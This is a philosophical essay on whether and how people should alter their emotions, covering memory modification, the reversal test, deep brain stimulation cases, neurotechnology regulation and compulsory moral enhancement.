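The philosopher Alexandre Erler thinks a person can choose freely and still end up living inauthentically. In *Does Memory Modification Threaten Our Authenticity?* (2011), he argues that deleting or altering memories can lead to this by giving us a false picture of our own lives, or by stopping us from responding to past events that we have reason to respond to. Suppose Paul once accused Ruth, in front of her friends, of cheating, and he has the memory removed because it makes him wince. He would no longer feel ashamed or try to make it up to her, even though he had humiliated her. He would also have lost some of the evidence he needs to judge the change, because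 he could not remember what he used to be ashamed of.

### What makes someone seem a different person

In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), the psychologist Nina Strohminger and the philosopher Shaun Nichols report five experiments on which changes make a person seem no longer himself. Members of the public judged imaginary cases, such as pills that each altered one part of a person's mind. Participants thought changes to moral traits affected identity the most. They thought memories mattered too, especially personal and emotional ones, but that changes to perception mattered about as little as changes to the body.

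Answers about imaginary pills may be a poor guide to how people react when someone they know changes. Strohminger and Nichols therefore recruited 248 people from online support groups for relatives of patients with one of three diseases for *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015). Patients with frontotemporal dementia, which often makes people callous or dishonest, seemed the most changed, then those with Alzheimer's disease, then those with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly attacks control of the muscles. Moral changes explained most of the difference. Neither memory loss nor emotional disturbance had a measurable effect of its own.

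On this evidence, Ruth would probably still recognise Paul if he only stopped being jealous, but she might not if the treatment also made him callous. However, relatives who join support groups may not be typical, and these patients had a disease that nobody chose. Strohminger and Nichols measured whether a patient seemed like the same person, not whether he really was.

People's own values seem to affect these judgements too. The philosopher Kevin Tobia found that people were more inclined to think a man was no longer the same person if he had changed for the worse than for the better. This suggests that asking whether someone is still himself is partly asking whether the change was good, and Paul would answer that by his new standards. Ruth's answer would be more informative, because the treatment would not have altered her. But she isn't neutral either, since she might be happy with a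 husband who never minded where she went.

### Adjusting the feelings that do the adjusting

Kaj Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature* describes a slide like Gandhi's, except that nobody has to pay the person to continue. A woman who finds the idea of permanent bliss unappealing has a bad day and alters her brain so that she always feels a little better. Permanent bliss then seems less unappealing, and she turns up her mood a little more. Each step is pleasant and also makes the next one look better.

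The novelist R. Scott Bakker's story "Crash Space" imagines people with almost complete control over their own emotions. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who commissioned it for a philosophy journal, points out that guilt can restrain people only if they can't switch it off. Someone who has turned down her guilt or her concern for the future has less of the feeling that would have stopped her from turning it down again. A moment of recklessness could therefore become permanent, because the reckless person would be the one deciding whether to change back.

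Suppose Paul has a dial for guilt. He shouts at Ruth one evening, feels too guilty to sleep, and turns the dial down slightly. This may be reasonable, since a sleepless night does Ruth no good. The next time he shouts at her, he feels less guilty than he would have before, but still guilty enough to stay awake, and he hesitates less before turning the dial down again. After a few months, he feels little guilt and sleeps well. If Ruth tells him that he has become unkind, he can hear what she says without feeling much need to do anything about it.

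Bakker calls a situation like this a crash space. Our usual ways of solving problems seem to apply but don't work. Like Yudkowsky, he thinks evolution prepared us for only a limited range of conditions. Paul consults his conscience about the dial as he would about anything else, but the dial controls his conscience.

People already adjust their emotions a little. A man who sits still for the dentist is suppressing his fear, and few people become fearless by doing this. But suppressing fear takes effort and the brain limits how far he can go, whereas the dial would remove both constraints.

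Feedback can also work in a person's favour. If a frightened man becomes slightly less afraid, he may be able to think more clearly about whether his remaining fear makes sense, and he might even decide to keep some of it. Much depends on which feeling a person adjusts. Paul needs some guilt or sympathy to see that he has been unkind to Ruth, but he doesn't need his jealousy of her colleagues. As the last section suggested, he can learn from small steps, as long as each step leaves him able to notice what went wrong.

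If he insisted on adjusting his guilt, he could have the dial return to its old setting after a week. He would then have his original conscience back when he decided about the next week, though remembering how well he had slept might still influence him.

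## Is waiting the safer choice?

If Paul waits, he keeps his jealousy for now but can still treat it later. That seems safer than a treatment he might regret, or one that might leave him unable to regret it. But waiting makes sense only if he loses little by it and somebody learns something useful in the meantime. Critics of waiting doubt that either condition holds.

### How would anyone become wise enough?

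Yudkowsky argues for waiting on the premise that people need maturity before they change themselves. On his website HedWeb, Pearce partly agrees, but sees this as a reason not to wait. He calls it a "bootstrap" problem because people may become wise enough to understand such changes only after making some of them. If so, a civilisation that waited until it was wise enough would never start.

Pearce suspects that wisdom depends partly on emotional enrichment. Suppose a man has been afraid of strangers since childhood. He avoids them, so he has never found out how many are friendly and can't tell how much of his caution he needs. He might learn more from a calm month than from another book about anxiety.

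Pearce adds that people will try to become cleverer whether or not they improve their emotions, and that this has dangers of its own. Extra copies of one gene, for example, improved the memories of mice but made them more sensitive to pain. If ambitious parents had rushed to give their children extra copies of that gene, he says, they might have had prodigies in constant pain.

Pearce's objection is a good one against waiting for complete wisdom, but weaker against waiting until we know more than we do now, since people also learn in ordinary ways. Psychiatrists have learned a lot about depression without first redesigning their own emotions. Also, if people are too foolish to judge a change in advance, they may be too foolish to tell afterwards whether it made them wiser. The man who feared strangers can check by talking to some and seeing how they treat him, but a woman whose treatment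 changed what she cares about has no such check. The objection therefore works best for changes that people can test with the judgement they already have.

### Emotions that change by themselves

A commenter on *Changing Emotions* argues that people can't preserve their emotions by leaving them alone. Adolescence, old age, strokes and falling in love all change who we are. Emotions are also part of a larger system, so if people become more intelligent and transform their surroundings, even unchanged emotions will have new effects.

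Paul's jealousy is an example. A clerk in 1850 who was just as jealous could brood at home or walk past the restaurant. Paul can read Ruth's messages, see when she was last online and look through the colleague's holiday photographs, and everything he finds gives him something else to worry about. His disposition may be no stronger than the clerk's, but it makes him jealous on more evenings, which may in turn strengthen it.

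Paul should therefore compare the treatment with how he is likely to change without it, since he can't assume he would stay the same. That doesn't make the treatment the better option. He can also change his circumstances, for instance by asking Ruth to put a password on her tablet. New circumstances affect when and how often people feel an emotion, but rarely leave them unable to feel it. The commenter doesn't favour rushing either, and suggests making large changes temporary so that people can decide about them after changing back.

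Readers of Yudkowsky's essay on intelligence had a similar argument about values. He warned that a person's goals might shift too gradually for her to notice. One reader replied that this already happens to everyone, and that we tend to be happy about it because our new goals seem better by our new standards. On this view, we wouldn't mind if an enhancement had the same effect.

Other readers disagreed. One answered that ordinary life turns few people into sadists and gives hardly any of those sadists godlike powers, so it is a poor guide to what drastic enhancement would do. Another pointed out that someone who deleted her own intelligence wouldn't regret it either. This reader also gave the less obvious case of a person who deletes her desire for company and withdraws from society. She might be content, but few people would choose this now. A third reader did worry about ordinary drift,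 and what natural changes in the brain might do to their values.

Being pleased afterwards is therefore weak evidence that a change was good, since the change itself can produce the approval. Ordinary, gradual change also has an advantage over sudden change. When a man slowly becomes callous, his friends may tell him so while he still has enough sympathy to listen. A treatment that removed his sympathy in an afternoon would leave them no time to do this.

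### Too anxious or not anxious enough?

People may also favour waiting just because they are used to things as they are. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the existing state. One of its examples is a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. About 60 per cent of the customers with the reliable supply preferred to keep it, and under 6 per cent wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among customers with the unreliable supply, 58 per cent preferred to keep theirs, and again under 6 per cent wanted to switch.

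Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. Their main example is intelligence, but they say the test also applies to emotional well-being. Suppose scientists develop a medically safe treatment that would make everyone slightly less prone to anxiety, and a critic opposes it. The test has four steps:

1. Ask whether lowering people's proneness to anxiety would be bad overall. The critic says it would, because calmer people would drive too fast and put off seeing a doctor.
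2. Ask whether raising it would be bad overall. The critic says yes again, because more people would be afraid to leave the house.
3. Ask the critic why neither change would be an improvement.
4. If the critic has no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

The third step depends on probability. If we graphed how well people's lives go at each level of anxiety, the line might have a few peaks, but most of it would slope. From any point on a slope, a small step in one direction is an improvement. It would be a coincidence if the present level were at a peak, so the critic needs a reason to think it is.

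The critic could say that evolution made us anxious for a reason. An ancestor who failed to notice one leopard lost more than one who ran from ten rustling bushes. This suggests that people who never meet leopards are now too anxious, though we may not be anxious enough about dangers such as cars and cigarettes.

Another answer is that the change itself would be disruptive. For example, we would have to rewrite safety warnings if the present ones no longer worried anybody. Bostrom and Ord reply that such disruption happens once, while the benefits continue. They accept this answer in some cases, such as a proposal to make everyone four inches taller, which would bring no obvious benefit and would make doorways too low.

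The critic could also worry that the treatment would replace people with different people. That worry is serious for a radical change, but a slight drop in anxiety would hardly turn someone into a different person. Bostrom and Ord point out that children change enormously as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them.

A critic may admit that some other level of anxiety would be better but still prefer to wait, for fear that something will go badly wrong during the change. Bostrom and Ord reply that the surprises could also be good. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or humour. Uncertainty is a reason not to change only if the expected losses are greater than the expected gains.

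Yudkowsky's second premise gives the critic a reason to think they might be. The graph shows what happens when anxiety changes and everything else stays the same, but the rest of a person's mind has adapted to the present level. A forgetful person may get through the day because she anxiously checks everything twice. This is a problem for the test, but less of one when the change is small, because she has time to start writing lists.

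### When the poison wears off

Bostrom and Ord devised a second version of the test that accounts for the drawbacks and risks of changing. In their story, adapted here to anxiety, a chemical gets into the water supply and makes everyone more anxious. Nobody can remove it, but doctors have a safe treatment that permanently reduces anxiety by the same amount. Most people would want the treatment, since it would keep their anxiety at its usual level.

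Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear from the water. If people do nothing, they will become calmer than they were before the poisoning. They could stay as anxious as they are used to being by reversing the treatment or adding more of the chemical. If they should do neither, Bostrom and Ord conclude, there is a strong case for giving people the treatment now, even though no one has poisoned the water. The result would be the same, and anyone who declines to reverse the treatment has already weighed the risks.

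In the original story, the chemical makes people less intelligent, and it would be absurd to poison the water again to stop them from recovering. The answer about anxiety is less obvious. Most people might welcome the calm, but a road safety expert could reasonably want to see next year's accident figures before deciding. Waiting for them would be sensible only if people could still reverse the treatment afterwards.

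The second test also has a weakness. By the time the chemical disappears, leaving the treatment in place is the easy option, so people may decline to reverse it because of the bias the test is supposed to remove. They would also know more than we do, because their doctors would have years of experience with the treatment, though the doctors would never have seen what it did without the chemical.

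Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord think, and that they overlook one way of meeting its burden of proof. The philosopher Jacob Nebel has argued that preferring the status quo is sometimes rational, because we can have reason to keep a valuable thing we already have even when we could replace it with something better, just as you wouldn't trade an old friend for a slightly funnier one. This might give Paul a reason to keep his jealousy if he treasures it as proof that he loves Ruth, but few people value their anxiety in this way.

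The test is also less informative about large changes, as Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote. Suppose the present level of anxiety is 60 out of 100 and the best level is 50. Going down to 55 would be an improvement, but going down to 5 could be a disaster, and we can't work out where to stop just from knowing that 65 would be worse than 60. The test is even less informative about a new emotion. People can't have less of an emotion nobody has ever had, so there is no opposite change to consider.

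### What waiting costs

The argument so far leaves out people who are miserable today. HedWeb compares their position with that of surgical patients before 1846, when the dentist William Morton demonstrated general anaesthesia in Boston. Within a year, surgeons on several continents were using ether and chloroform. Nobody understood how these drugs worked or had ruled out brain damage that might appear years later. Pearce agrees that long trials would have been more prudent in an ideal world, but thinks it would have been callous to make patients wait thirty years for the results. He admires the English doctor John Snow, who used anaesthetics carefully, standardising the doses and watching his patients closely.

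Pearce also notes that we demand far more proof of safety from a new aspirin than from a drug that might save someone with AIDS. He reasons the same way about mental pain. If everyone were already fairly happy, he thinks it would be foolish to risk that happiness for more, and he advises people who are satisfied with their lives to be cautious. But he thinks hundreds of millions of people are not in that position, and that comfortable people find it too easy to be patient on their behalf.

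The comparison with anaesthesia is limited because ether wore off, and the patient woke up with the same values and could say whether she was glad to have had it. If a doctor redesigned her emotions, her opinion of the change might not be independent of it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Two women, each with forty years to live, are offered a treatment for anxiety. The first is mildly anxious, and the treatment has a 70 per cent chance of making each year of her life 10 points better. The second is severely anxious, and it has the same chance of making each year of hers 50 points better. For both women, there is a 30 per cent chance that it will make each year 20 points worse. If they wait ten years, researchers will be able to tell them for certain whether it would help.

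If the first woman has the treatment now and can't undo it, she can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point a year, or 40 points over forty years. If she waits, she avoids the harm and has a 70 per cent chance of thirty good years, so she can expect 0.7 × 10 × 30 = 210 points. But if she can have it now and stop after one bad year, she can expect 0.7 × 10 × 40 − 0.3 × 20 = 274 points.

| | Act now, permanent | Act now, can stop after a year | Wait ten years, then decide |
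|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly anxious | 40 | 274 | 210 |
| Desperately anxious | 1,160 | 1,394 | 1,050 |

The mildly anxious woman should wait if the treatment is permanent and go ahead if she can stop it. The desperately anxious woman should go ahead either way, because ten more years of misery would be worse for her than the risk. But if a permanent failure made each year 100 points worse, acting now would be worth only 200 points to her, and she should wait too.

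The middle column assumes that a woman harmed by the treatment will want to stop. If the treatment also made her approve of the harm, she would never ask her doctor to reverse it. The figures for a permanent treatment would then apply to her, even if her doctor could reverse the treatment quickly.

The last column assumes that the researchers learn something. If everybody waits and nobody studies the treatment, the mildly anxious woman will face the same gamble in ten years with only thirty years left to benefit, and her 40 points will have shrunk to 30. Pearce's bootstrap problem is most damaging to the case for waiting here, because the delay is worth nothing to her unless someone tries the treatment, or at least studies it.

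Both women are also still alive in ten years. Some severely depressed people would die before then, and for them waiting would be the irreversible mistake.

### Which changes should wait?

Paul has little reason to put off becoming calmer about work dinners, since he will still care enough about Ruth to notice if it goes badly, and he can then stop. A severely depressed patient has even less reason to put off a treatment that she can stop.

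The case for waiting is much stronger when a treatment is permanent and the person is already fairly content. It is also stronger for any treatment that might weaken the feelings a person needs to recognise a mistake, such as sympathy or guilt, even if the treatment would be easy to reverse. The same is true of adding new emotions or completely removing old ones, because nobody knows what odds to put in the table for these changes or how bad the worst result would be.

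Genetic changes are harder to classify. Pearce argues that parents who have children in the usual way pass on the biology of suffering, and a child who inherits a tendency to severe depression can't undo that either. If the parents could choose a gene variant that millions of cheerful people already carry, they would know something about how such lives go, and they would also know the risk they accept by waiting. With a gene that no human has ever had, they would be experimenting on their child, and might not know the result until the child was forty.

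The hardest case is a person in unbearable distress whose only remaining hope is a permanent and poorly understood change. She has the most to gain from acting now, but her despair may make it hard for her to judge the risk.

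## Should doctors or the state decide?

A person in despair may be a poor judge of a risky treatment, so it seems sensible to let someone else help her decide. A doctor is the obvious choice, because he has treated other patients and her illness hasn't affected his judgement. With most treatments he can only advise her, since she can choose not to take the pills. But in deep brain stimulation, a surgeon puts electrodes in her brain and a battery under the skin of her chest, and a doctor controls the dose by setting the strength of the current.

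### A little happier

A 33-year-old German man had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. When his battery needed replacing, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried several settings and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10. Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins discussed the case in *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (2012), and Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes what the man felt:

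| Volts | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | About normal | About normal |
| 4 | 10 | None |
| 5 | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They agreed on 3 volts, which would also make the battery last longer. The next day the man felt fine, but he asked Synofzik to turn the current up before he went home because he wanted to be a little happier in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused. He said that constant rapture might be unhealthy and that people should leave room for their moods to rise and fall. The man gave in, but he soon stopped coming to his check-ups and his doctors lost track of him.

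Synofzik and his colleagues argue that doctors have no duty to go beyond an established therapeutic level just because a patient asks them to, just as patients don't choose the settings of their pacemakers. Synofzik and his colleagues see nothing wrong in principle with using stimulation to make people happier, but they object that nobody has shown that it benefits people, that it could do severe harm, and that it is expensive. The objection about expense is weaker in this case because the man already had the device.

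The comparison with a pacemaker isn't very good, because patients can't feel which heart rate is safe, but this man knew better than Synofzik how he felt at 4 volts. He also made his request at 3 volts, when his mood was about normal, so we can't dismiss it as an effect of the higher setting. However, he wanted to feel that way for weeks after trying 4 volts only briefly, so he couldn't know what those weeks would do to him.

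In *Elevated Mood States in Patients With Parkinson's Disease*, 9 of 82 patients with brain stimulators developed an abnormally high mood, though such episodes rarely amount to mania. *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) describes two patients who became hypomanic, or mildly manic, without realising it. Their families noticed, and the hypomania went away when doctors adjusted the current.

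Nautilus also describes an American woman in the 1980s who could control her own stimulator. Her doctors gave it to her for chronic pain, but she discovered it was erotic and sometimes spent whole days pressing the button. Over two years she lost interest in her husband and children, neglected to wash, and developed an open sore on the finger she used. Her family finally pressured her into getting help.

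These cases give doctors a good reason to limit the current and insist on check-ups, but they don't show that a patient should aim for a normal mood rather than a better one. The neurologist Helen Mayberg, who pioneered brain stimulation for depression, says it isn't her job to make people happy. She wants to bring patients from minus 10 to 0 and leave the rest to them. But doctors disagree about what is wrong at minus 10. Mayberg thinks depression is an active mental pain that she must remove, whereas Schlaepfer thinks it is mainly an inability to feel pleasure. Even doctors who only want to treat the illness may therefore aim at different moods.

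Doctors or the state could share the decision with the patient. According to *The Place of Local Field Potentials in Deep Brain Stimulation Programming*, patients with Parkinson's disease can already adjust the strength of their stimulation up to a limit. If Synofzik had let his patient choose any setting up to 3.5 volts and asked a relative to watch for signs of mania, the patient might have kept coming to check-ups.

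### Which patient should the doctor ask?

Sharing the decision is harder when the current affects the patient's ability to decide. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease who became manic three years after he got his stimulator. He behaved chaotically, had an inflated idea of his own importance and ran up serious debts. When his doctors adjusted the current, his insight returned, but he could no longer get out of bed. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) recount that the range of usable settings had shrunk as his disease progressed, until none let him both think clearly and move about.

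He could live in a nursing home with a clear mind, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself. His doctors asked him while the stimulator was off, the only time they considered him competent to decide. He chose the ward, so they had him legally committed to a psychiatric hospital and turned the current back on.

The doctors let him choose, but they decided which state he would be in when they asked him. They had good reason to ask him without stimulation, since he couldn't weigh his options when he was manic. Like Parfit's nobleman, he was making a decision for a later self who might object to it. His case is easier than the nobleman's because his later self would have lost his judgement, not just changed his ideals. But his judgement may also have been distorted without stimulation, because someone who can't get out of bed may agree to almost anything that lets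 him walk.

In *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, Meier and D'Sa (2025) suggest that doctors offer to ask such patients twice, once with the stimulator on and once with it off. They imagine a woman with Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. When her stimulator is on, her mood is low, and she refuses a difficult operation that might remove the cancer. When it is off, she feels more confident and wants to try it. She understands the operation equally well both times.

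Meier and D'Sa list five things the doctor could do if the answers differ. He could follow the answer she gives in her usual state, her latest answer, or her first. He could record her reasons in each state and show them to her in the other. Or he could change the treatments on offer until she chooses the same one both times. They don't say which is best. Showing her the recorded reasons would take a lot of time, but she would learn what she had thought in the other state. If her answers still differed, she couldn't consult a neutral version of herself, because her stimulator is always either on or off.

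Meier and D'Sa add that a doctor may suggest this test to a competent patient but can't insist on it. Switching off the current also doesn't always bring back the earlier person. *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a man who became irritable and preoccupied with gambling after his doctors changed his stimulation. He refused to come back for an adjustment until the police stopped him for dangerous driving. When his doctors turned the device off, his tremor and stiffness came back at once, but he stayed manic.

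### Devices that adjust themselves

These stimulators deliver a current that somebody has set in advance. A newer kind monitors the brain's electrical signals and stimulates only when it detects a certain pattern. In 2021, the psychiatrist Katherine Scangos and her colleagues reported on a severely depressed patient who had one. They first put temporary electrodes in several parts of the patient's brain to see what happened there when symptoms were bad. *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders* reports that fast activity in the amygdala, a region involved in fear and other emotions, identified the bad periods with 87 per cent accuracy. The implant responded to this signal with short bursts of stimulation elsewhere in the brain. *The Targets of Deep Brain Stimulation in the Treatment of Treatment‐Resistant Depression* calls this closed-loop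 therapy.

One patient's improvement is weak evidence, especially since ordinary stimulation has a mixed record in depression. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* cites a trial in which 10 of 25 patients improved significantly, but also two large trials that ended early because stimulation did no better than the control treatment. Researchers are now testing whether self-adjusting stimulation works better. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* describes a trial in which patients get stimulation in response to their brain signals for one period and on a fixed schedule for another, without knowing which is which. Other researchers are looking for better signals. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* reports that the psychiatrist Valerie Voon's team studied 26 depressed patients and found a signal that tracked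 passing anxiety. *Next-Generation Neuromodulation for Anxiety* describes a similar effort to map the brain circuits involved in obsessive-compulsive disorder.

Even if a device adjusts itself, someone has to decide what counts as a bad mood. *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* describes research from the neurosurgeon Sameer Sheth's laboratory in which three severely depressed people spent nine days in hospital. They frequently rated how depressed they were while electrodes recorded their brain activity, and the researchers then looked for activity that went with lower ratings of depression. The patients therefore had a say in what the signal meant, but somebody else chose the questions. Someone would also have to choose how bad a patient must feel before a device responds.

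Suppose a woman gets a device like this for depression and does well on it. Two years later her husband dies, and at the funeral the signal crosses the threshold. The device begins to relieve her distress, perhaps before she notices any change, whereas she would at least have had to decide to take a pill. The signal may show that she feels terrible, but not that she has good reason to. If Kahane is right that we should grieve for the people we love, the device is relieving grief she should feel.

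Her doctor could give her a switch to pause the device for a day. He could also ask her, when she is well, which kinds of unhappiness she would want it to leave alone. She might say grief, and perhaps guilt when she has hurt somebody. It may not be possible to build a device that follows these instructions, since an electrode in the amygdala may record much the same activity in grief as in depression.

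### What the new rules cover

In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. Neurotechnology means any device that reads or alters the nervous system. The recommendation is guidance for national policies and is not legally binding, according to UN News (2025). Some countries already have binding rules. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information taken from it.

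UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology is clearest about people who don't want to use it. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* says people should be able to decide at any time whether to use it, and states should ban direct or indirect pressure to use it for enhancement. A brochure from three UNESCO national commissions adds that states should not allow its use for social control or to make people conform, for instance in their political opinions. Employers may offer it only to workers who opt in, and healthy children should not use it to improve their performance.

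The rules are less helpful to someone who wants more than his doctor will give him. Under the recommendation, states should treat enhancement differently from therapy and work out which enhancements are acceptable. The German patient's request was on the border between the two, because he had an illness, already had the device, and wanted a stronger dose of the same treatment. Inside Privacy also mentions a principle that people should use neurotechnology only in proportion to its purpose and on the basis of scientific evidence. This supports Synofzik's refusal for now, but if a good trial showed that people lived well at 4 volts, later doctors would need another reason to refuse.

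The brochure also asks states to deal with "closed-loop environments", such as games that respond to a player's brain signals. A company that sold such a game would have an interest in the player's mood that her doctor doesn't, because it earns more if she keeps playing. A right to consent only partly protects her, since she may agree to play without knowing what the game is designed to make her feel.

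### Should the state make us kinder?

UNESCO's rule against social control treats it as dangerous for a government to change its citizens' emotions. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think we may be in greater danger if nobody changes people's emotions. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they defend moral enhancement, which means altering people's motives or emotions, usually by biomedical means, so that they act better.

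Persson and Savulescu argue that our emotions evolved for life in small groups. We care a great deal about a few people and the near future, but very little about distant strangers or how many of them are suffering. This mattered less when nobody could do much damage. Now a few people might be able to kill millions with a weapon or a virus, and billions of us are changing the climate without meaning any harm. It is also much easier to do harm than good. Most drivers could kill several people by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many.

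They doubt that education and democracy will solve the problem in time, partly because voters share the same short-sighted emotions, so they want scientists to look for ways to make people more altruistic and fair. In a 2008 article they suggested that a safe and effective treatment should be compulsory, like schooling or fluoride in drinking water, because the people who most needed it would be the least likely to volunteer.

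Their argument about weapons depends on a very effective treatment. Suppose one person in a million would release a deadly virus if they could. That is 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If everyone were treated and the treatment worked on 99 per cent of those 8,000, 80 would still be willing to release the virus, and one might be enough. No available treatment comes close to working that well. The ethicists Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine reviewed seven interventions that supporters had proposed, and concluded that none worked well enough to be practical. This isn't surprising, since citalopram may make people hesitant rather than good, and oxytocin probably doesn't make them more trusting.

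The argument about climate change may not require treating everyone, which would weaken the case for compulsion. If a treatment made half the population slightly more concerned about their grandchildren, that might be enough to change an election. The critic Terri Murray adds that laws and social pressure already change how people behave. A ban stopped smokers from lighting up in restaurants without first making them more altruistic.

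### The freedom to fall

John Harris, who doubted that citalopram improves people's morals, has a deeper objection to moral enhancement. He takes it from *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that someone who can't do wrong deserves no credit for doing right. If a drug made it impossible for Paul to read Ruth's messages, he would no longer be resisting temptation when he left her tablet alone.

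Persson and Savulescu reply that some people are already too kind to seriously consider a cruel act, and we don't consider them less free than the rest of us. If a treatment gave Paul the same motives and reasons as a naturally trusting husband, he would be just as free. The philosopher Thomas Douglas, who introduced the idea of moral enhancement in 2008, adds that some emotions get in the way of acting well. A judge who hates her own aversion to people of another race may find it easier to be fair without it, though she could still choose to be unfair. Harris's objection also seems to assume that a person isn't free if earlier causes made his action certain, which most philosophers deny.

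These replies are good when someone chooses the treatment, but less convincing when the state imposes it. A naturally kind woman owes her character to her genes and upbringing, but no official decided that her feelings were unacceptable and replaced them. A woman whose feelings were replaced in this way could have equally kind motives and still have been wronged. The ethicist Vojin Rakić accepts voluntary moral enhancement for roughly this reason but rejects the compulsory kind.

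The ethicist Mark Walker defends moral enhancement by comparing it to education. We send children to school whether they like it or not, and teachers try to make them kinder. He argues that any objection to doing this biologically would also be an objection to doing it in a classroom. But a pupil can argue with her teacher, her parents can find out what the school is teaching her, and she can still decide at twenty that her teacher was wrong about something. A biological treatment would be comparable only if it also left people able to reject it.

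Harris's example of Jasper Schuringa, the passenger who overpowered a terrorist, matters more when a treatment is given to everyone. A gentler population would commit fewer assaults, but fewer people might be willing to stop one.

In reply to the worry about freedom, Persson and Savulescu imagine a "God Machine", a computer that reads everyone's thoughts and intervenes only when someone is about to do something terrible. A man who intends to murder someone finds that he has changed his mind. People would remain free to lie, sulk and break promises, and potential victims would gain the freedom that murder takes away. The machine would interfere much less than a drug given to the whole population, but somebody would still have to decide which acts were terrible enough to prevent.

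### Putting it in the water

If the state made moral enhancement compulsory, it would also have to decide whether to tell anyone. In *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* (2019), the philosopher Parker Crutchfield argues that it should keep the programme secret. If the treatment ought to be compulsory because it would prevent a catastrophe, he reasons, then it is a public health measure, and a covert programme would serve the values of public health better than an open one. He does not try to prove that the treatment ought to be compulsory.

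Crutchfield's case for secrecy is stronger than it sounds. If the programme were open, some people would refuse, and the state would have to fine them, imprison them or hold them down. A secret programme would need no such force. It would reach everybody equally, including those most likely to hide from it, and people could carry on with their own plans without knowing about it. He concludes that a secret programme would protect liberty, equality and even autonomy better than an open one.

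The philosopher Alexander Zambrano questions whether changing people's morals is a matter of public health at all. A secret programme would also differ from fluoridation in an important way. People know when their town adds fluoride to the water, so they can read the research, complain about side effects and vote for a council that will stop. If a moral drug were added secretly and a woman became unable to stand up to her boss, neither she nor her doctor would connect this with the water. The programme might therefore do widespread harm without anyone complaining.

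If the state put an emotion-altering drug in the water supply, officials who drank the water would be altering the judgement they needed to supervise the programme. If they drank bottled water instead, a small group with unaltered emotions would be governing a population whose emotions they had chosen. Philosophers call this kind of unchecked power over others domination, and it would exist even if the officials were kind.

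Crutchfield argues that if moral enhancement should be compulsory, it should be secret. Someone who is certain that a government should never secretly drug its citizens can accept this argument and conclude that moral enhancement shouldn't be compulsory.

### Whose morals?

In 1952 an English court convicted the mathematician Alan Turing of gross indecency for having sex with a man. To avoid prison, he agreed to hormone treatment meant to suppress his sexual desire. The state thought his desires were immoral, doctors had a way to reduce them, and Turing had technically consented. The British government apologised in 2009, long after his death.

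Soviet psychiatrists went further and diagnosed political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", a supposed illness whose symptoms could include a wish to reform society. They confined the mathematician Leonid Plyushch to a psychiatric hospital and gave him strong antipsychotic drugs. Some of the doctors may have sincerely believed that anyone who risked so much to criticise the government must be ill.

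Persson and Savulescu could reply that these were abuses, and that a better government would choose better targets. The bioethicist David DeGrazia suggests targeting only traits that every reasonable moral view condemns, such as sadism, prejudice against outsiders and a lack of empathy. Hardly anyone would defend sadism, but people who agree that prejudice is bad often disagree about who is prejudiced. They can also agree and be wrong. Few people in authority in 1952 would have considered Turing's conviction an example of prejudice.

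Anger would be an especially tempting target because it often leads to violence. Srinivasan would point out that many people also respond to injustice with anger, and that the state may be responsible for the injustice. A government in the American South in 1965 could have sincerely believed that a drug against anger would prevent riots. It might have been right, but the people who took the drug would have lost a fitting response to what that government was doing to them.

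Paul's jealousy is a milder case. A minister might notice that jealous men sometimes hurt their wives and propose to reduce jealousy in all men. He could have better statistics than Paul on how much violence this would prevent. But he wouldn't know whether Paul had ever been violent, or how much jealousy a good marriage should contain. Being elected doesn't make him an expert on that question, and if Persson and Savulescu are right about human emotions, he is probably as short-sighted as his voters.

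A doctor's claim to decide is more limited, which makes it easier to trust. Synofzik knew something about the effects of high settings that his patient didn't. He was responsible for one man, who could complain, ask for a second opinion or leave, and who eventually left. If the doctors in Tübingen were too cautious, other doctors could be bolder and everyone could compare the results. Doctors are much less trustworthy when they work for a state that has already decided what their patients should feel, as Turing's and Plyushch's doctors did.

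A state could keep some of these safeguards by offering moral enhancement only to people who wanted it. Persson and Savulescu are right that the most dangerous people would probably refuse. But friends and relatives who hadn't taken the drug could say whether the volunteers had become kinder or only more obedient, which nobody could do if everyone took it.

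## Would a far more capable mind do it better?

Synofzik knew that 4 volts would make his patient very happy, but not what a month at 4 volts would do to him. A minister planning to make everyone kinder would know even less about each person he treated. Yudkowsky hopes for help from an AI that could see much further ahead, which he calls an "artificial grownup" in *Changing Emotions*.

He claims only that if a mind far more capable than any human wanted for people what they would want for themselves after enough thought, it could change their emotions deeply with less risk of disaster than they or their doctors could. Someone can agree with this and still doubt that anybody will build such a mind, or think it would be wrong to accept its help however competent it was.

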